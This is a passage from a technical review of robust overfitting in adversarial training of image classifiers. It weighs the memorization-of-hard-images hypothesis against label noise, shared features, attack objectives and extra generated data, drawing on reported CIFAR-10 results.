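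A bigger problem for their interpretation is that the fitting uses inherited labels. Finding the true probabilities of perturbed images would require labels drawn from those probabilities, but the validation images have the labels of their clean originals, which are also noisy according to this theory. The fitting therefore adjusts the network to predict the original labels of perturbed images it hasn't trained on. Robust test accuracy measures the same thing, so the method could work well even if no attack ever changed a true label.

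### More smoothing for harder images

Lee and colleagues designed a method that ties the amount of smoothing directly to difficulty. Difficulty-proportional label smoothing uses their error counts from the first 90 epochs of ordinary adversarial training. If $e_i$ is the count for image $i$, the method rescales the counts to run from 0 to 1 and gives the image's label a probability of $\lambda_i$:

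$$s_i = \frac{e_i-\min_j e_j}{\max_j e_j-\min_j e_j},\qquad \lambda_i = 1-(1-\lambda)\,s_i$$

The other classes share the remaining probability equally. Training then continues with these fixed soft labels. With $\lambda=0.5$, the value for CIFAR-10, three made-up error counts give the following targets:

| Image | Errors in 90 epochs | Difficulty $s_i$ | Probability of the label | Probability of each other class |
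|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical ship | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Bird in foliage | 36 | 0.4 | 80% | 2.2% |
| Truck labeled "ship" | 90 | 1 | 50% | 5.6% |

In the actual PGD-AT run on CIFAR-10, labels kept an average of 89.7%, which implies an average difficulty of only about 0.2. Most of the smoothing therefore went to a minority of images. As a control, Lee and colleagues ran uniform smoothing with nearly the same average, giving every label 90%. The table shows robust accuracy under Adaptive Auto Attack:

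| Training | One-hot labels | Uniform smoothing | Difficulty-proportional smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD-AT, 8/255 | 51.80% | 51.99% | 54.03% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES, 8/255 | 54.08% | 54.02% | 55.19% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-AT, 2/255 | 83.04% | 83.13% | 84.51% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES, 8/255 | 28.05% | 27.83% | 29.68% |
| STL-10, PGD-AT, 8/255 | 33.12% | 32.05% | 34.75% |

On CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT, uniform label smoothing gained 0.2 points and difficulty-proportional smoothing gained 2.2. Since the total amount of smoothing was almost identical, the difference must come from which images received it. In another experiment, smoothing only the labels of hard images raised robust accuracy, while smoothing only the labels of easy images lowered it.

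This is the clearest evidence in these studies that the targets for hard images matter more than the targets for other images, but it concerns peak accuracy more than the decline. The runs in the table ended ten epochs after the first learning-rate drop, and the baseline of 51.80% is far above the 46.07% that the same kind of network reached after 200 epochs. Lee and colleagues address the decline with training curves, which show that the new labels stop the network from fitting many of the hard images and narrow the gap between training and test accuracy.

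At a perturbation budget of 2/255, removing the hardest tenth of the images slightly lowered robust accuracy, but softening their labels raised it by 1.5 points. The hard images seem to be useful at this budget, as long as the network doesn't have to fit them with full confidence.

Much of the gain at 8/255 comes from reducing the influence of hard images. Lee and colleagues reached 53.20% robust accuracy when they used the same difficulty scores to give these images less weight and kept their one-hot labels. Softening the labels instead raised robust accuracy by 0.8 points and clean accuracy from 86.10% to 87.13%.

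Robust accuracy can stay high with little label information for the hardest images. With $\lambda=0.1$, the hardest image has a target of 10% for each of the ten classes, which gives no information about its class. Robust accuracy was still 53.92%, almost the same as at $\lambda=0.5$, although clean accuracy fell by 2 points.

The gain in robust accuracy from pruning may have come only from training on fewer images of difficult classes, such as cats and dogs. That explanation doesn't apply to difficulty-proportional smoothing, which raised robust accuracy by 3.5 points on the five harder CIFAR-10 classes and by 1.0 point on the five easier ones.

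The theory behind the method is weaker than the experiments. Lee and colleagues claim to prove that each label's probability should be proportional to the strength of the image's robust feature. In their two-class model, though, the quantity they optimize is linear in these probabilities, which can each range from 0.5 to 1, so the best solution sets every probability to either 0.5 or 1. With only two classes, a label with a probability of 0.5 contains no information, so this solution keeps some one-hot labels and discards the others, which is essentially pruning.

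Smoothing can also make a network look more robust than it is when the attack is weak. With PGD-AT on SVHN, difficulty-proportional smoothing raised accuracy under PGD from 52.88% to 76.53%, but under Adaptive Auto Attack only from 35.20% to 42.01%. Lee and colleagues recognized this as a sign that the network's gradients had become less useful to the attack, and had already used the soft labels only in the training update to reduce the effect.

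They also compared the main methods in a single setup, with a WideResNet on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy was 52.84% for temporal ensembling, 52.94% for self-adaptive training, 53.49% for distillation with weight averaging, and 53.98% for their own method. Temporal ensembling improved on one-hot labels by only 1.0 point, whereas Dong and colleagues, who proposed it for adversarial training, found a gain of 2.9 points at the best checkpoint. Each group found its own method to be the most robust, so small differences in ranking probably mean little.

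### Confident teachers and unlearnable images

Soft labels from another network can also make robust overfitting worse. Lee and Chung studied adversarial distillation, in which a student network learns to match a robust teacher's predictions on perturbed images. More robust teachers often produced less robust students. When the teacher was an earlier version of the student network, using its most robust checkpoint reduced the student's overfitting, but using its final checkpoint increased it.

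Their explanation extends their theory of unlearnable images to distillation. With two classes, let $s$ be the probability that the teacher gives to the correct class, and let $\sigma(f)$ be the student's probability for the perturbed image, where $f$ is the student's output in favor of that class. The derivative of the distillation loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f} = \sigma(f) - s$$

On an unlearnable image, the student starts near 50%. If the teacher is at 50% too, the derivative is close to zero and the student has almost nothing to fit. If the teacher is near 100%, the derivative is about −0.5, the same as with a one-hot label. The student can't detect the feature that makes the teacher confident, so it can match the target only by memorizing the image's noise.

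Lee and Chung prove that a student with the uncertain teacher becomes robust on new learnable images and stays robust for longer than memorization would normally take. With the confident teacher, the student's robust error stays at about one half or higher. In this theory, the confident teacher gives the correct class based on a real feature of the image, but this harms the student because it can't use that feature.

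To test this on real images, they trained students with five distillation methods and two teachers. They measured each teacher's uncertainty by its entropy, which is 0 for a prediction of 100% and about 2.3 for an even guess over ten classes. On the unlearnable images, one teacher had an entropy of 0.059, which makes its targets almost one-hot, and the other had an entropy of 1.882. The averages over the five methods were as follows:

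| Teacher | Clean accuracy, final | AutoAttack, final | Drop in robust accuracy from peak to final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident on unlearnable images | 84.33% | 40.68% | 7.23 |
| Uncertain on unlearnable images | 85.10% | 50.59% | 0.53 |

The two teachers had different architectures and training, and the second may simply be less confident about everything. Lee and Chung also used distillation in their replacement experiment, in which up to 20% of the training images are unlearnable, and the results make that explanation less likely. With the confident teacher, the decline grew with the share of unlearnable images, much as it had in PGD-AT. With the uncertain teacher, robust test accuracy stayed stable even at 20%, and robust training accuracy leveled off below 100%, as expected if the student did not fit some of the unlearnable images.

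### Do soft labels work because one-hot labels are wrong?

Dong and colleagues, like Dong, Liu and Shang, take the success of soft labels as support for their view that one-hot labels are noisy in adversarial training. *Soften to Defend* also reports that the gradient of the loss keeps growing after the learning rate drops, as it does in standard training when a network memorizes many wrong labels. But correctly labeled images that a network can fit only by memorizing them could presumably have the same effect.

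Soft labels also limit confidence on images with suitable labels. Temporal ensembling, for example, applies its penalty to every training image. Limiting confidence on all images equally doesn't seem to be enough, since uniform smoothing left most of the decline in place. The softening has to reach the hard images, but hard images can have correct labels. An unusual ostrich, a blurred cat and a truck mislabeled "ship" can all have the same difficulty score and get the same amount of smoothing.

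Difficulty-proportional smoothing corrects wrong labels poorly. In the example above, the mislabeled truck gets a target of 50% for "ship" and only 5.6% for "truck", whereas self-adaptive training can move almost all of the probability to "truck". If wrong labels caused most of the robust overfitting, self-adaptive training should produce the more robust model, but in the comparison by Lee and colleagues its robust accuracy was about a point lower.

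Changing the labels isn't necessary to stop the decline. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, adversarial weight perturbation nearly closed the gap between the best and last checkpoints while keeping every one-hot label. In Lee and Chung's theory, an uncertain target protects the student even though the confident target is correct.

Human judgments could show whether the decline comes from noisy labels or from memorizing any image that the network can't otherwise learn. Researchers could show people perturbed training images that networks struggle to fit, and sort the images by whether people still classify them easily or find them ambiguous. They would then train one network with soft labels only for the clear images, and another with soft labels for an equal number of ambiguous ones. If noisy labels cause the decline, softening the clear images' labels should do little. If memorization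 causes it, softening them should help about as much as softening the ambiguous images' labels, provided the two groups are equally hard for the network.

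## Does robust overfitting occur without hard or noisy data?

Robust overfitting can occur without wrong labels, at least in linear models. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) proved in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* that a linear model can lose robustness by fitting its training data too closely, even if every label is correct and no attack changes the right answer. It is less clear whether this loss of robustness also occurs without hard examples, because noiseless data can still contain examples close to the decision boundary.

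### Linear regression with perfect labels

In Donhauser and colleagues' regression model, each input $x$ has $d$ independent, normally distributed coordinates. The label is exactly $\theta^\star\cdot x$, where $\theta^\star$ is a fixed vector of length 1. There are more coordinates than training examples, so many linear models fit every label perfectly, and gradient descent finds the one with the smallest weights. They compared this solution with ridge regression, which penalizes large weights and therefore fits the labels less closely.

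The test attacks have Euclidean size $\epsilon$ and move inputs only at right angles to $\theta^\star$, so they never change the true label. Let $p$ be the model's error along $\theta^\star$, and let $q$ be the length of its weights in all other directions. The average squared error under attack is

$$p^2 + (1+\epsilon^2)\,q^2 + \sqrt{\frac{8\epsilon^2}{\pi}\,q^2\,(p^2+q^2)}$$

Without an attack, the two errors count equally. Under attack, $q$ counts more, because the attack works only through weights in irrelevant directions.

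For example, with twice as many coordinates as training examples, the perfect fit has $p^2=q^2=0.25$. Multiplying all its weights by 0.8, a rough stand-in for ridge regression, gives $p^2=0.36$ and $q^2=0.16$. This looser fit raises the clean error from 0.50 to 0.52 but lowers the error under attack at $\epsilon=0.4$ from 0.77 to 0.73.

### Adversarial training with perfect labels

Donhauser and colleagues studied adversarial training on clean data, using logistic regression with two classes. The label was the sign of the first coordinate, and the attacks could change each coordinate only by a limited amount. In simulations with 1,000 training examples and 8,000 coordinates, test error under attack kept rising as they weakened the ridge penalty, well after the model classified every attacked training example correctly. Stopping gradient descent early also gave a more robust model than training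 to the end.

These simulations also test the idea of implicit label noise. At $\epsilon=0.1$, ordinary attacks push about 8% of the training examples across the true boundary, so their labels become wrong. Donhauser and colleagues repeated the training with attacks that can't push examples across the boundary. The models still overfitted, and their robust error was about the same.

Noise can even improve robustness in this setting. Without a ridge penalty, training with large attacks that crossed the boundary produced more robust models than training with attacks that didn't, because the crossing attacks kept the training loss from reaching zero. Flipping enough training labels had a similar effect, although a well-chosen ridge penalty worked better.

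### Hard examples in noiseless data

Donhauser and colleagues suggest that the harm comes from the smallest margins. An example's margin is its distance from the decision boundary on the correct side. As the training loss approaches zero, the model moves toward the solution that maximizes the smallest margin, while a ridge-penalized model has a larger average margin.

The true rule uses only the first coordinate. Its margins average 0.80, but the smallest of 1,000 is typically about 0.001. To raise that minimum, the model must put weight on other coordinates that happen to favor the right labels in the training set, all of which an attacker can then use.

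Suppose a model gives a weight of 0.87 to the first coordinate and 0.05 to each of 100 irrelevant ones. With $\epsilon=0.1$, an attack on the irrelevant coordinates shifts the output by $100\times0.05\times0.1=0.5$. The model gets 17% of clean inputs wrong and 42% of attacked ones, while the true rule makes no errors on either.

This explanation is compatible with the memorization hypothesis. An example with a margin of 0.001 has a correct label, but the model can fit it comfortably only by using random values that won't recur in new examples. The definitions used for images would count this as a hard example and fitting it as memorization. Donhauser and colleagues didn't test whether the overfitting disappears without the examples nearest the boundary, but they point out that the model has to adjust to the margins of all its training examples, so a few extreme ones may not be responsible.

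### From linear models to networks

Their evidence from neural networks is limited. They took the handwritten 1s and 3s in MNIST and removed every image that any of three small networks needed more than 100 epochs to fit. Networks with one hidden layer, trained on 2,000 of the remaining images, still had clearly lower robust test accuracy at the end of training than at their best checkpoint.

This suggests that removing difficult images doesn't always prevent a decline. However, Donhauser and colleagues mention attacks only in the test procedure, so they may have trained these networks on clean images. Their filter also measures how quickly a network fits an image, which may not match how hard the image is under attack. On CIFAR-10, Dong, Liu and Shang ranked images by robust accuracy and ended the decline by removing the hardest 30%.

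The linear theory also fails to predict the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues found in deep networks, on all four of their datasets, when the attack limited the Euclidean size of the perturbation. Under the same kind of limit, adversarially trained logistic regression gains almost nothing from a ridge penalty.

The theory covers only the solutions that gradient descent reaches in linear models, so it does not show that every model that fits its training data perfectly is fragile. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) points out this limitation in earlier work, noting that other perfectly fitting models might be more robust.

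### Misleading features after the learning-rate drop

Wang and colleagues describe adversarial training as a game between an attacker and a learner. The two stay roughly in balance until the learning rate drops and the network can fit attacked images that used to fool it.

The proposed explanation for the harm is that the network learns to associate some patterns with the wrong class. For example, if attacks before the drop often make the network mistake training images of horses for dogs, the attacked images contain patterns that it associates with dogs. After the drop, the network learns to label these images "horse" anyway, so it starts to associate some dog patterns with horses. An attacker can then make it mistake a test image of a dog for a horse by adding such dog patterns, which are easier to find when starting from an image of a dog.

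According to the explanation, mistaking horses for dogs in training should lead a network to mistake dogs for horses in testing. Wang and colleagues compared training errors before the drop with the change in test errors afterward, for every pair of classes. The predicted correlation grew after the drop and stayed close to zero in a network without one. Test errors between pairs of classes also became more symmetrical.

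Another test used the network from epoch 60 to examine attacked test images that a later network misclassified. As robust overfitting got worse, the earlier network's output showed less and less evidence of the wrong class in these images. This also fits the explanation, since attacks no longer needed to add many features of another class.

These results largely describe memorization in other terms, because the images that supply the misleading patterns are hard images, which attacks fool before the learning rate drops. But the results imply that the damage spreads differently. A training image of a horse that attacks cause the model to classify as a dog should do more harm than an image of an ostrich that resembles few other training images. Removing only such horses should mainly protect test images of dogs.

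Wang and colleagues also designed ReBAT, a remedy that uses a smaller learning-rate drop and penalizes differences between the network's predictions and those of a copy with averaged parameters. On CIFAR-10, the AutoAttack accuracy of a PreAct ResNet-18 fell from 47.51% to 42.31% with PGD-AT but rose from 51.13% to 51.22% with ReBAT. However, the averaged copy's predictions act much like soft labels, so the memorization hypothesis also predicts a smaller decline.

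### Features shared between classes

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* offers an explanation of robust overfitting that doesn't require hard or mislabeled images. Some features belong to more than one class, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. They help a network rule out birds and cats, but they also raise the output for the wrong vehicle. According to this account, the network learns shared features early in training, then drops many of them to reduce the training loss further.

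The paper measures how much each feature contributes to the output for a class, averages these contributions over attacked test images, and compares the averages for each pair of classes. The sum of the positive similarities is the class attribution similarity, or CAS. A higher CAS means that the classes share more features. The results for CIFAR-10 were as follows:

| Training budget ε | CAS, best | CAS, final | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, final |
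|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 31.3% | 28.1% |

CAS and robust accuracy fall together, and both fall less at larger budgets. With soft labels from a teacher network, neither changes much between the two checkpoints. But this is only a correlation. A network that memorizes hard images with one-hot labels also learns to separate the classes more sharply, and that sharper separation could lower CAS without causing the loss of robustness.

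The paper supports its explanation with a model of three classes. Each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two, all with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The loss depends on the strongest wrong class, so a shared feature helps only as much as the weaker of the two. Working through the loss shows that training gives shared features no weight once the budget exceeds

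$$\epsilon_0 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\mu-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right)$$

With $\mu=1$ and $\sigma=0.5$, this threshold is about 0.36, while a class's own feature remains useful up to 0.5. The paper proves that giving some weight to shared features would still make the classifier more robust. But the model describes only the end of training, so it doesn't show a network learning shared features and then dropping them.

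If one-hot labels alone made networks drop shared features, robust accuracy should also decline when networks train only on easy images. Liu and colleagues found no decline when they trained on the easiest 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The explanation could still hold if those networks kept their shared features, but nobody has reported their CAS.

According to the paper, the network also memorizes training images during the decline, which lowers the training loss further. Shared features may therefore explain why memorization harms ordinary test images, but the evidence doesn't show that they are a separate cause of robust overfitting.

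### An attack with the wrong objective

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) attributes robust overfitting to the training objective. Training the network to lower the cross-entropy loss is a sound way to reduce errors, because the loss is an upper bound on the error. But an attack can raise this bound without causing an error.

For example, suppose one perturbation gives the correct class 11% probability and every other class less. A second gives the correct class 49% and a wrong class 51%. The losses are 2.2 and 0.7, so an attack that maximizes cross-entropy picks the first, although only the second causes an error.

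Their attack, BETA, instead maximizes the difference between the output for a wrong class $j$ and the output for the correct class $y$:

$$\max_{j\neq y}\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ \big[f_j(x+\delta)-f_y(x+\delta)\big]$$

It runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest difference. The network then trains on this perturbation with ordinary cross-entropy. This method is called BETA-AT. The table shows the robust accuracies of ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with ten-step attacks. APGD is the version of PGD used in AutoAttack.

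| Test attack | PGD-AT, best | PGD-AT, final | BETA-AT, best | BETA-AT, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 46.74% | 39.90% | 45.67% | 45.39% |
| PGD-40 | 45.91% | 39.45% | 45.22% | 45.00% |
| BETA | 43.64% | 40.21% | 44.54% | 44.36% |
| APGD | 44.36% | 42.62% | 44.32% | 44.12% |

BETA-AT shows almost no decline under any of these attacks. The size of PGD-AT's decline is less certain, because its final network was 2.7 points more accurate under APGD than under PGD-10, even though APGD should be the stronger attack. If we take the lowest accuracy in each case, the decline is 4.2 points for PGD-AT and 0.2 for BETA-AT. Robey and colleagues don't report AutoAttack results for BETA-AT.

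The cross-entropy attack doesn't always cause robust overfitting, although some researchers conclude that robust overfitting is an artifact of that attack. Networks trained on easy images avoid this overfitting under ordinary PGD-AT, which uses the attack. Soft labels and adversarial weight perturbation also nearly eliminate the decline in robust test accuracy without a new attack objective.

Memorization could explain their result too. With ten classes, BETA searches for a perturbation toward each of the nine wrong classes, so it may find stronger attacks that make hard images more difficult to fit. Wang and colleagues likewise reduced the decline by raising the training budget above 8/255 after the learning rate dropped. Comparing how well BETA-AT and PGD-AT networks fit the hardest training images would help show whether the new objective works by preventing memorization.

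### Adding images without removing any

More training data can eliminate the decline in robust accuracy even though the hard images stay in the training set. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with and without 500,000 extra machine-labeled photographs. Robust accuracy fell soon after the learning-rate drop, but only in the run without the extra photographs.

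Generated images have the same effect. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained a diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise, on CIFAR-10 alone. They then used its images to train WideResNets with TRADES for 400 epochs.

Every epoch contained 50,000 images. In the runs with up to a million generated images, 15,000 of these were originals and 35,000 were generated. The table includes the average number of times that each image appeared:

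| Generated images | Appearances per original | Appearances per generated image | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | – | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 120 | 280 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 120 | 140 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 120 | 70 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 120 | 28 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1,000,000 | 120 | 14 | 63.35% | 63.50% |

The gap shrank from 9.1 points to less than one with 200,000 generated images and vanished with 500,000. Each original image appeared equally often in the runs with 50,000 to a million generated images, so less training on the originals can't explain the improvement across those runs. The hard originals also made up the same share of every batch.

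Longer training didn't bring the decline back. A 2,400-epoch run used 20 million generated images, with originals making up a fifth of each batch. Its robust accuracy was 67.31% at the best checkpoint and 67.30% at the last. Each original appeared about 480 times in that run. In a run without generated images, robust accuracy had fallen by 9.7 points by the time each original had appeared 400 times.

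*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains classifiers on generated images and also aligns their internal representations with those of a diffusion model. The paper reports that the two methods improve robustness in complementary ways on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

### Can memorization explain the effect of more data?

Defenders of the memorization hypothesis can reply that the network no longer fits the hard images. Wang, Pang and colleagues found that training accuracy fell and test accuracy rose as they added generated images. A network of fixed size may have too much else to learn to fit the hard images as well. Under the hypothesis, robust overfitting comes from fitting hard images, not from having them in the training set, so a training set that keeps the network from fitting them should also prevent robust overfitting.

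Another possible reply is that extra images make some hard images easier to learn. A network has to memorize a lone photograph of an ostrich, but a hundred varied ostriches may teach it to recognize their necks. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, an earlier version of their work, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) looked for the CIFAR-10 image most similar to each added image. The extra photographs often matched test images, while images made by cutout, mixup or CutMix (pasting part of one image into another) mostly matched training images. The extra photographs therefore seem to show more of the variation in the test images.

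Generated images are less obviously able to do this, since the diffusion model was trained on the same 50,000 photographs as the classifier. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) attributes the benefit of generated images to their greater diversity compared with ordinary augmentation. A diffusion model might produce useful variations on a photograph of an ostrich, but if it is the only ostrich in the dataset, the training data doesn't show what other ostriches look like.

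The generated images might also help because they are unusually clear. For their set of one million, Wang, Pang and colleagues generated five million images and kept the 20% of each class that a standard classifier scored highest. But training on five million unselected images also produced no decline in robust accuracy, which was 64.05% at both checkpoints, so clarity can't be the whole explanation. They even suggest that the generated images help partly because some are hard to classify under attack.

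The missing measurement is robust accuracy on the hardest original images during training with generated data. If that accuracy stays low, the results fit the memorization hypothesis. If the network fits those images almost perfectly without losing robustness, then memorizing hard images isn't enough to cause robust overfitting, and a shortage of data must be part of the explanation.
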